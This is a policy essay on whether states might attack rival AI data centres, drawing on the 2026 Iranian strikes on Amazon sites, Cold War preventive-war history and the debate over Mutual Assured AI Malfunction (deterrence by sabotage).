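Iran's attacks on Amazon are the best evidence so far of how data centres cope with war. On 1 March 2026, soon after the bombing of Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). 404 Media counted around 60 Amazon services down at first.

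Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", separate data centres that can stand in for each other. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this protects customers from a local fire or power failure. The attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so many customers' backups failed along with their main systems.

Recovery has been slow. In July Iran's state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site, so some of the losses there may date from after March. Tom's Hardware reported in *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* that Amazon had long since moved its customers elsewhere and that the new attack seemed to have no effect on its services.

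In mid-September Amazon gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Amazon said most customers had been able to restart in other regions, from backups or from data they could still reach (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). More than six months after the first attack, it was still replacing equipment and had not said when full service would return.

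Data survived if a copy was kept in another part of the world, but some was lost when the only copies were in neighbouring buildings. Any competent AI company could protect its weights for very little money by storing a distant copy.

Moving computing work to another site is harder than moving data. Amazon can find room in Europe for an airline's booking system because the system needs relatively few computers. A training run that fills a campus can move only if another campus of that size is free or its owner will turn other users away. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce AI computing capacity is. The attacks therefore suggest that ordinary cloud services can survive the loss of a few sites with some disruption, but they are weaker evidence about frontier AI training, which nobody is known to have been doing at these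 sites.

### Burying and dispersing data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country can't reliably protect a superintelligence project from attack. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and can manoeuvre in flight. Building deep underground takes three to five times as long, so an 18-month project would take between four and a half and seven and a half years. They put the total cost at several hundred billion dollars, which would leave less money for chips.

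If a country built the world's largest supercomputer under rock to protect it from a strike, engineers would have to cool it there, and enlarging the site would be prohibitively difficult if the project later needed ten times as many chips. A rival could sabotage the site during the long construction, or threaten something else the country values. Rock also gives no protection from hackers or disloyal staff.

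The cost of a buried site looks less prohibitive than it did in 2025. Amazon alone plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure, so a government that thought its survival was at stake could pay for one. Construction time is the bigger obstacle, but a gradual approach to superintelligence leaves more time to build. A country that expected superintelligence in ten years could start digging now and finish in time, but if it expected superintelligence in three, it would have to rely on some other protection.

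The UAE's plans show how builders respond to a real threat. The UAE had intended to put a 5-gigawatt AI complex, one of the largest outside the United States, on a single ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened the site and mapped its location, which was not publicly known. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, says the complex will now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are also considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first phase is expected to go ahead with some added protection. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take, and G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned.

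Dispersing chips may be the more practical defence. If a country spreads its chips evenly over 10 sites, an attacker has to destroy nine sites to eliminate 90% of the country's computing power. With 100 sites, the attacker has to destroy 90, and could hardly present that as a limited action. Smaller sites are also harder to find.

Spreading training across distant sites is difficult because chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, and distance slows the exchanges. Developers can let each site work for longer between exchanges, usually with some loss of efficiency. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023, so distributed training works at least on a moderate scale. IAPS accepts that hardened sites or distributed training might allow American development to continue under attack. But it notes that computing power is still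 very centralized, and that the time and money needed to change this might let China catch up.

AI computing could become easier to disperse as AI takes over research. Thousands of automated researchers running separate experiments need to exchange data less often than the chips in a single training run, so their owner could spread them over many ordinary data centres. Attacks on a few giant campuses would then do less damage during an intelligence recursion than they would today.

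### What a delay is worth

The case for attacking is much weaker if an attack would only delay a rival's AI. In the earlier example of two equal states, an attack that destroyed a tenth of all the benefits made sense if the chance of a decisive advantage was above 11%, but that calculation assumed the attack would end the danger permanently.

Suppose instead that it delays the rival by two periods. The attacker then keeps its half share for two more periods, which is worth 0.45 + 0.405, or about 0.86, today (with the same discount factor of 0.9). The attack costs it 0.5. If the rival's AI might not be decisive anyway, the attacker gains the 0.86 only some of the time, so the chance of a decisive advantage has to be above 58% for the attack to pay:

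| Delay that the attack causes | Chance of a decisive advantage that makes attacking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| One period | Never worthwhile |
| Two periods | Above 58% |
| Five periods | Above 27% |
| Permanent | Above 11% |

If the attack would destroy half of the benefits, even a five-period delay is not worth the cost.

These figures assume that the attacker gains only a few more periods of the status quo from the delay, but it might gain more. China is only months behind, so it could take the lead if an attack set the United States back ten months, provided that American retaliation didn't destroy China's data centres too. The same delay would be far less useful if China waited until a recursion had widened the gap to several years. A government that mainly feared loss of control would gain little by taking the lead in the same race. It would need to use the delay to negotiate a halt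 with the rival it had just attacked.

An attacker could also strike again whenever its rival rebuilt. Repeated strikes would hold back the rival's computing power far longer than a single strike, but they would mean a continuing war against a nuclear-armed state.

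## Who would attack, and how likely it is

The closest precedents for a superpower deciding whether to attack another's AI project are three Cold War cases in which a superpower considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme but held back. The United States considered attacking the Soviet programme in the 1940s and China's in 1963–64, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China's in 1969.

### Three decisions not to attack

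Until the Soviet test of August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. American officials expected this monopoly to last longer, since the CIA's best guess for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The monopoly also gave them limited military power. In mid-1948 the United States had about 50 bombs, and its planners didn't know where most of the Soviet nuclear sites were. A year later a committee of officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee concluded that this would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

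Many Americans also thought starting a war was wrong. When the navy secretary publicly called for one in August 1950, President Truman disowned the idea, and a week later he described preventive war as a weapon of dictators. We can't be sure how much this principle would have mattered if American atomic bombs had been enough to win quickly. A country with decisive AI would be able to win quickly, so American restraint in 1950 is only weak evidence of what such a country would do.

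President Kennedy was so worried about a Chinese bomb that he seriously considered using force to prevent one. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists tactical nuclear strikes and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants among Kennedy's options. In July 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who wasn't interested in acting against China. By 1964 a State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would change too little to justify great military risks. American intelligence also couldn't be sure it had found every important site. That September President Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The two administrations differed largely in how much they thought a Chinese bomb would matter.

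In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and dozens of soldiers died. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, though it had few ways to deliver one. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities, and the Nixon administration made clear it would disapprove. The Soviets also couldn't be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, and they risked a long land war with a country of about 800 million people. In September the two premiers met, and border talks began the next month. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet leaders meant to attack or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating.

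The 1969 Sino-Soviet crisis most closely resembles the AI case, because China, the target, could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. A handful of unreliable Chinese weapons seems to have been enough to make the Soviet Union cautious, and China now has several hundred.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) looked for patterns in every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. In later work, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Most happened during wars that had started for other reasons, as with the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway and Iraq's bombing of the unfinished Iranian reactor at Bushehr. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann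 and Kreps, 2012) found only two peacetime strikes, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

A state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if it had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states had opposed foreign policies. The estimated effect of violent conflict is statistically significant but imprecise. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps' data and code and got the same estimate, 2.845, with a standard error of about 1. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of that estimate to more than one and a half times it.

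All three predictors apply to an American attack on China, which is authoritarian, opposes many American policies and fought American troops in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Only the last two apply to a Chinese attack on the United States, which is a democracy. But the finding about autocracies may partly reflect which countries attacked, since several were democracies that worried about what dictators would do with a nuclear bomb. American democracy may not make Chinese leaders less afraid of American superintelligence.

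The most alarming result is that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to discourage states from attacking. But individual cases suggest that both sometimes did. Fuhrmann writes that the United States spared Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because the military consequences looked too severe. India held back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because its officials feared condemnation, and President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected a severe political reaction.

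One possible explanation is that the statistical study grouped attacks with serious plans for attacks. Fear of retaliation may stop a president from approving a plan without stopping generals from drawing it up. The study also covered only targets without nuclear weapons, so it doesn't show how a government would respond to the threat of nuclear retaliation.

States have seldom attacked the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed country. Fuhrmann's history includes only one case, in which Iraq fired Scud missiles towards Israel's Dimona plant during the 1991 Gulf War and missed. He also lists a few attacks that were considered. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, Soviet leaders thought about attacking China in 1969, and Libya looked for help to bomb Dimona in 1981.

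Would-be attackers often wanted a partner, and most failed to find one. Libya approached Iraq and the Soviet Union, and Israel asked Iran in 1977 to help bomb Iraqi facilities. The Soviet Union asked Washington to help it attack a South African plant. A partner shares the blame and can promise not to take the target's side. A government planning to attack an AI project might also look for a partner, and the target might hear about the plan as a result.

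Fuhrmann and Kreps thought in 2012 that an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a war directly. Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, after Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes twice in the previous year. The prediction failed, but its reasoning fits what happened fairly well, at least for Israel.

It is less clear that the campaign begun in February 2026 was mainly about the nuclear programme. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, doubts it, because an American official described Iran's conventional missiles as the short-term threat and the first days of bombing hit no nuclear sites. But CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program* suggests that the early bombing may have left out nuclear sites because the 2025 strikes had left few worth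 hitting.

In the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test, nobody is known to have started a war against a nuclear-armed state mainly to stop its arsenal from growing. That record doesn't rule out a substantial risk. If the chance of such a war had been 1% a year, there would still have been a 46% chance of getting through all 77 years without one. Over a ten-year approach to superintelligence, the same yearly rate would add up to almost 10%. The record does make a much higher rate unlikely, because at 4% a year the chance of avoiding such a war for 77 years would have been only about 4%.

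### Why a monopoly may be more dangerous than a race

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory of preventive war to AGI in a study for RAND. They put aside the question of whether AGI is coming and ask how states would respond if rapid progress continued. Their four variables, as quoted in Import AI, are:

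- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- how much those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

A state that expects good relations with a stronger one has little reason to attack it. As Fuhrmann notes, it is unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British nuclear facilities in the early 1950s. The United States and China are not friendly in this way, but they need not believe that war is inevitable. If a dispute over Taiwan seemed certain to end in war, the same AI project would look much more threatening.

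Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Leaders could hold all of these expectations during a gradual approach to AGI, but mainly near its end.

An earlier version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* used three scenarios to explore how these pressures might lead to war. Both versions found that war was unlikely in absolute terms, and that a country with a monopoly on AGI would be more likely to attack a rival that was catching up than a country without AGI would be to attack the one about to get it first.

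A country with a monopoly on AGI may be more likely to attack than a rival trying to prevent that monopoly, even though the rival might end up dominated and the monopolist might only return to equality. The monopolist has better evidence because it has seen what AGI can do, while a rival attacking before AGI exists would be risking war over a machine that nobody has built. The monopolist may also have a better chance of success, since its AI could help it find targets, break into networks and defend against retaliation. And the rival may be able to catch up without war by copying or stealing the technology, whereas the monopolist has few peaceful ways to prevent that.

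An invented example shows how these advantages could outweigh the leader's weaker motive. Suppose the follower would lose 60 units if it were dominated, while the leader would lose only 20 if its monopoly ended. The follower's attack has a 20% chance of preventing its loss, so the expected benefit is 12 units. The leader's attack has an 80% chance, so the expected benefit is 16. If the follower would lose 15 units to retaliation and the leader 10, only the leader gains on average by attacking.

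Models of nuclear programmes offer some support for this. *Replication Data for: Unfair fights* describes a bargaining model in which a larger initial gap in power makes preventive conflict more likely, partly because a much stronger state can be more certain of the result and partly because it loses less by fighting. In this model, a rising state that is about to draw level is less of a danger than people have long supposed. If AI works the same way, a wide American lead would be more dangerous than a close race between two countries.

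The historical record also partly fits. The countries that carried out the peacetime strikes of 1981, 2007 and 2025 all had nuclear weapons (though Israel has never confirmed that it has them), and their targets had none. Egypt, which would have been trying to prevent an Israeli nuclear monopoly, had plans to destroy the Dimona reactor in 1967 but didn't carry them out.

But Israel could bomb Iraq without risking nuclear retaliation. An American government with an AGI monopoly couldn't bomb China without that risk unless its AI had already made China's nuclear weapons useless. The United States also once had a nuclear monopoly and did not fight to keep it. The asymmetry therefore seems most likely to hold once AI has begun to weaken the rival's deterrent. Gradual progress makes this situation less likely, because a follower only months behind would get AGI before the leader had much time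 to use its monopoly.

The study also creates a problem for anyone who advises governments, because if belief in transformative AI makes attacks more likely, telling officials how powerful AI may become could increase the danger. In *Import AI 430* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asks whether it is better to tell policymakers about this in depth or mostly to avoid the subject. Most people's instinct is to inform officials anyway, and Clark notes that the case for this isn't airtight. It still seems the better choice, because officials would find out anyway once AI did something spectacular, and a government that learned of the danger during a crisis would have less time to consider alternatives to an attack.

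### Weighing a strike against nuclear war

When both sides have nuclear weapons, the attacker exchanges one danger for another. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a strike would cut a country's chance of being dominated by 10 percentage points but add 5 points to the risk of nuclear war. If D is the harm of being dominated and N is the harm of nuclear war, the strike prevents an expected harm of 0.10 × D and adds 0.05 × N. It pays only if

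0.10 × D > 0.05 × N,

which means that domination has to be more than half as bad as nuclear war.

A 10-point reduction in the chance that a rival dominates is a lot to expect from one strike. The strike helps only if the rival is on course to get the technology first, the technology is decisive, the rival wants to dominate, and the strike prevents that domination rather than only delaying it. If the chances of these are 50%, 50%, 80% and 50%, they multiply to 10%. The next table varies only the chance that AI would be decisive and keeps the added risk of nuclear war at 5 points.

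| Chance that the AI would be decisive | Reduction in the chance of being dominated | How bad domination must be for the strike to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | More than a quarter as bad as nuclear war |
| 50% | 10 points | More than half as bad |
| 25% | 5 points | Worse than nuclear war |
| 10% | 2 points | More than two and a half times as bad |

Few people would consider living under foreign domination worse than a nuclear war, so a government that put the chance of decisive AI at 25% or less should normally not attack its rival's data centres. A leader who expected to lose power, and perhaps to face trial or death, might judge differently, because domination might be much worse for that leader than for ordinary citizens.

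Covert sabotage might pass this test much more easily than bombing. If it cut the chance of domination by 2 percentage points and raised the risk of nuclear war by 0.2 points, it would pass if domination was more than a tenth as bad as nuclear war. The largest uncertainty is the 0.2 figure, since the victim might discover the sabotage and respond with more than sabotage.

If a rival could lose control of a superintelligence that might then kill everyone, reducing that risk by 10 percentage points would justify raising the risk of nuclear war by 5 points. But an attack would reduce the risk by less than 10 points if the attacker then built a similar system itself. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) argues that shared risks such as misalignment could instead create the conditions for cooperation.

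### The leader, the close follower and Russia

Stokes's report for CNAS divides the route to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. The temptation to attack should be greatest in the two middle phases, because there is little to prevent while both countries are still far from AGI, and an attack comes too late once both have it.

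The leader has the best means of attack but little need to use them while it stays ahead. The United States can also slow China with chip controls, which are much less dangerous than a strike. It would have more reason to attack if China were about to overtake it, or if it had a monopoly that China was about to break. Even a successful attack wouldn't protect a monopoly for long, because the United States would have to keep attacking every Chinese developer that recovered, and possibly developers in other countries that had downloaded Chinese models.

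The close follower has more to fear from the leader's success, but the leader could destroy its own project in retaliation. China trails by only some months, and it may do better by spying and copying than by starting an exchange of attacks on data centres. It would have a stronger motive to attack if an intelligence recursion began to widen the gap, since waiting would then make catching up harder. IAPS expects China to notice this in time, but also sees a reason for it not to panic, because even superintelligence would struggle to neutralize China's nuclear weapons before China realized what was happening.

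A follower may therefore be most dangerous once it is no longer close behind the leader. By then it has lost hope of catching up, it has little to lose from retaliation against its own AI project, and it may believe that its missiles will work for only another year or two.

Russia is already in something like this position. It has more than 4,000 nuclear warheads but no AI developer near the frontier, so retaliation against Russian data centres would do little to set it back in the AI race. Its claim to be a great power rests heavily on nuclear weapons, so it would lose more than a richer country if AI made them useless. On motive alone, Russia might look like the most likely attacker of the three.

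Russia would have to worry about both the United States and China. Suppose it expects to be dominated by whichever country gets superintelligence first, and gives the United States a 60% chance of being first and China 40%. If Russia destroyed the American project and China then succeeded, Russia would have started a conflict with the United States and still ended up dominated. To be safe, it would have to stop both countries, and China is its most important partner. China also has more to gain than Russia from an attack on American AI, which gives Russia a reason to let China take the risk.

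A nuclear power in this position may find it easier to change how it would use its weapons than to attack a data centre. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker nuclear states that are losing ground. They cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was designed to ensure retaliation even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. A modern version might reassure a government that feared sudden defeat, but it would also raise the risk of accidental nuclear war, even if that government never attacked an AI project.

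### Doubts about war, and answers to them

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that any state would start a preventive war over AI, but they question most of those reasons themselves. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may be less likely to attack, but they may also neglect the risk of losing control of their own AI, so their disbelief isn't worth preserving as a safeguard.

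The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that leaders will risk nuclear war to prevent a shift in power, but weaker evidence that they would bomb a nuclear power to prevent one. Kennedy's blockade stopped short of an attack and left Khrushchev time to withdraw, which he did in exchange for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Spying might also make any lead short-lived, which would weaken the case for attacking, but only if the government considering an attack knew that its spies were succeeding. A government could also overestimate its own strength. Rendall and colleagues note that secret cyberattacks might have disabled some of a country's defences before a crisis began. Its leaders would then take a hard line without knowing how weak they were.

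Their more convincing route to war starts with Taiwan and its chip factories. An AI race would increase the tension between Washington and Beijing and make it more likely that a crisis over the island turned into a war. Neither government would have to choose a preventive attack on AI in peacetime. Once they were already fighting, attacking data centres would add much less risk than it would have in peacetime.

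An attack during a war fits the record better than a surprise attack does. Most of the strikes that Fuhrmann and Kreps counted took place during wars, and Iran was already being bombed when it attacked Amazon's data centres. An open attack by the United States or China on the other's AI sites therefore seems considerably more likely as part of a war over Taiwan than as the cause of one. The AI race could still contribute to such a war by making both sides less willing to back down.

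### The controversy over the CNAS report

Many people outside the field first heard about preventive attacks on AI in September 2026, from news coverage of a report that the think tank CNAS had published on 27 August. The report, by Stokes, deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific programme, recommends that Washington rehearse a possible intervention against a Chinese AGI project, but does not recommend carrying out a strike. It also recommends setting up diplomatic channels with China and making sure that AGI is on the agenda.

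At an online event about the report, Stokes made a more concrete proposal than an exercise. He said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, which could include espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. Press coverage also quoted him as saying that conventional bombs could destroy data centres, but that using them would cross a major threshold in relations with China. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, his report calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

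The headlines were less careful. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, stayed fairly close to what Stokes had said, although "consider" could mean anything from studying strikes to favouring them. On the same day Guancha, a nationalist Chinese news site, reported that an American think tank had "proposed" attacking China's data centres, and quoted the verdict "extremely reckless". A week later WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) described a mad proposal that the United States "should" bomb them. The German article also described the target as superintelligent AI, while the report is about AGI.

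According to Guancha, critics accused the think tank of using a technology that doesn't exist yet as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure, which is a reasonable objection even to the milder version. Stokes could reply that governments often plan for actions they hope never to take, and that an exercise might convince officials that a strike would be a disaster. But Chinese officials can't easily tell an exercise meant to test a bad idea from one meant to prepare for it. If they judge American intentions by the headlines, they have a reason to move their AI work into hardened or secret sites, which would make it harder for Washington to see how close China was to AGI.

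## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

An American exercise on striking Chinese data centres would alarm Beijing partly because Beijing would have to guess its purpose. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025, would replace this guesswork with open threats. Each great power would warn the others that it would sabotage any project that looked like a bid for AI dominance. A government that expected sabotage would have little reason to make such a bid.

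The argument assumes that a state with sole control of a superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, and that a state that lost control of one would threaten everyone's. Rivals who understood this would rather sabotage the project than wait for it to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could do so today, because frontier AI is still easy to attack and a country that tried to protect it properly would fall behind in the race.

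### Prediction or recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as the situation the great powers are already in. TIME's essay *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* sets out the same proposal but says that states "may soon enter" such a dynamic, and that it will become the default as they become aware of it.

A threat restrains only people who know about it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it. Each government must expect sabotage, which mostly depends on whether it thinks its rivals regard frontier AI as decisive or extremely dangerous. There is little sign that Chinese leaders regard it as decisive, and no government has said openly that it would sabotage an intelligence recursion. The great powers can therefore badly damage each other's projects, but they don't yet deter each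 other by threatening to do so.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that they couldn't tell whether Hendrycks and his co-authors were predicting this regime or recommending it. A reader defending the proposal in the article's comments replied that they were doing both, because AI projects are vulnerable today and states should work to keep them vulnerable.

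Delaney later split the prediction into three claims for IAPS, taking the United States as the leader, and gave each a probability:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence (70%).
- If so, Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

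Multiplying these gives about 25%. Read strictly, the estimate leaves out the best outcome for MAIM, in which the threat works so well that no attacks are needed. Someone who shares Delaney's other judgements should therefore put the chance that threats of sabotage slow American AI somewhat higher, though probably still below half.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the possible attacks in order of severity:

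| Rung | What the attacker does | What the target learns |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the project is doing and how far along it is | Usually nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Uses hackers or insiders to make training fail or go badly | Nothing, if it blames its own mistakes |
| Open cyberattack | Visibly disrupts data centres, or the power and cooling they need | A rival objects and can reach the project |
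| Physical attack | Destroys data centres or other AI infrastructure | The rival is willing to risk war |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI | Continuing could cost more than the project itself |

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they want states to improve their cyberweapons so that nobody has to consider missiles.

Abecassis, in the essay for MIRI, writes that an escalation ladder gives the target a chance to back down before the damage becomes severe, and lets an attacker who is unsure whether a mild measure will work try it before a harsher one. Escalating gradually may also make a threat more believable. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so Washington might dismiss another one until Chinese hackers had disrupted something.

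However, sabotage at the two lowest rungs does not warn the developer. A developer who thinks a failed training run was bad luck will try again. An attacker who wants the failure to serve as a warning has to admit responsibility, which gives up the deniability that made covert sabotage attractive.

### Measures to keep the threats under control

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to discuss their escalation ladders openly, mainly so that rival governments know each other's ladders in advance. A government whose data centre suffers a cyberattack can then recognize the attack as a limited response to its AI project rather than the start of a war.

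They also want both sides to leave their AI exposed to attack. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences. A side that felt safe from retaliation might have been more tempted to strike first. Similarly, a country that buried its data centres would look as if it were preparing a bid for dominance.

Two further measures would limit the damage if threats failed. Governments could put large data centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They could also open the data centres to inspection, so that nobody bombed one that was only serving customers. Because human inspectors might steal secrets, Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the developer was keeping to the rules.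 Hendrycks and Khoja describe later research on such methods as promising but still at an early stage.

Some of these measures have awkward side effects. Remote sites make an attack less deadly, but they also make it easier for a leader to order one. Security is even harder to get right. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that it would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing models, yet weak enough for rival states to spy on projects and sabotage them. This balance seems hard for a company to maintain, because criminals may find the weaknesses that foreign intelligence services rely on, and the company has its own trade secrets to protect.

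Barnett and Scher think stability depends on how well states can see each other's progress, how well they can sabotage it, and how long a state needs to get from a permitted activity to a dangerous one (the breakout time). Governments could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling chips or deleting AI systems that can automate research, but a rival would struggle to confirm that no copies of those systems remained. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under deterrence by sabotage as high, the same as in an American race for dominance, and the risk of losing control of AI as medium, compared with high in the race.

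### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under nuclear deterrence, a state that suffers a first strike can still destroy the attacker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* expresses the effect in a formula. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π (pi) is the chance of destroying the rival's whole arsenal. Suppose I is 10 and D is 100. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, the prize has to be worth more than 22. If it has a 10% chance, the prize has to be worth more than 1,000. Nothing similar protects the loser of a race to decisive AI, because the winner could prevent retaliation.

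Under MAIM, a state therefore threatens to disable its rival's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. They also use it to answer Wildeford and Delaney, who list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that sabotage of AI lacks them or may lack them:

- a clear red line
- an attack that the victim can see coming
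- certainty about who attacked
- weapons that survive a first strike
- retaliation that is almost sure to get through
- weapons that stay under their owner's control
- a shared understanding of all this

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution. A state sabotages a project because the project threatens it, without waiting to be attacked. The prospect of sabotage can discourage a developer even if the developer would never learn who did it.

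This is correct, but retaliation and attribution still pose problems. The attacker may not need to retaliate, but the target might. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so fear of retaliation might deter a state from sabotage. The reader who defended MAIM calls this "effective hardening", since a promise of massive retaliation could protect a data centre as well as burying it in rock would. Attribution also matters once a state wants something from its rival, because a developer who doesn't know who wrecked a training run doesn't know whose conditions to meet.

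In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, makes a more basic criticism. MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas nuclear peace depended on neither being able to do so and escape retaliation. A government with a secure nuclear force can wait when a warning is ambiguous because its missiles will still work later, but one that relies on sabotage has to worry that it will lose its chance to act.

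### Whether the threat would make anyone stop

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had already objected that the threat of sabotage may not deter. A state would lose about as much by halting its AI programme as by having a rival sabotage it, so it might as well continue and hope the programme survives.

Abecassis thinks sabotage would probably only delay a project, which makes continuing it even more attractive. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which hacking or even missile strikes stopped development, though the sample was small.

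A simple calculation shows how strong the objection is. Let V be the value of winning the race and s the chance that the project succeeds despite sabotage. Let c be the added cost of racing, compared with stopping. Racing is then the better choice if

sV > c.

If the prize is worth 100 and racing costs 5, a state should race whenever it has more than a 5% chance of success. To deter that state, a rival would have to convince it that sabotage works at least 95% of the time, and hardly any kind of sabotage is that reliable.

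Now suppose that the attack also destroys other things the state values, worth L, whether or not the project survives. Racing is then better only if

sV > c + L.

| Other losses from the attack (L) | Chance of success that makes racing worthwhile | How often sabotage must work to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 5% | At least 95% of the time |
| 20 | Above 25% | At least 75% |
| 50 | Above 55% | At least 45% |
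| 100 | Never worthwhile | Need not work at all |

Even unreliable sabotage can deter a state if it does enough other harm, but the state has to expect that harm. If it thinks there is only an even chance that its rival would carry out the attack, a loss of 50 counts as 25.

The top row describes deterrence by denial, since the threat is only that the project will fail. The threats in the other rows also include punishment. Abecassis doubts that denial alone could stop a state that thinks its survival is at stake, and warns that adding punishment makes uncontrolled escalation more likely.

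An attack on data centres also inflicts some punishment, because a missile that stops a recursion destroys computers that could earn money from customers. The RAND objection therefore works well against a threat to all advanced AI, but less well against a threat that spares the commercial industry.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, goes further, proposing that countries publicly agree to punish anyone who breaks a treaty severely enough to outweigh the advantage they gained. In the example, that means making L larger than V. Nobody could enforce the agreement against a country that had already won, so Manheim hopes a future superintelligence would take note of it and remedy the breach. That depends on the AI caring about what people agreed before it existed.

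Hendrycks and Khoja answer the RAND objection mainly by claiming less for MAIM. Even if a rival races regardless, they argue, threats can make it avoid the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion. The rival would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, other states would know that it was hostile and could consider stronger action. They also don't believe a state would race at all costs if it expected such a response.

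The first two points are reasonable, and they would make MAIM useful for slowing a race even if it couldn't stop one. The third is weak, because a country that fears sabotage has good reason to protect its data centres whatever it means to do with them, as the UAE did after Iran's attacks. If others treat protection as proof of hostility, they may attack a country that only wanted to be safe. The table shows that a state doesn't need to be determined to race at all costs, because ordinary self-interest is enough to make it race if the prize is large enough.

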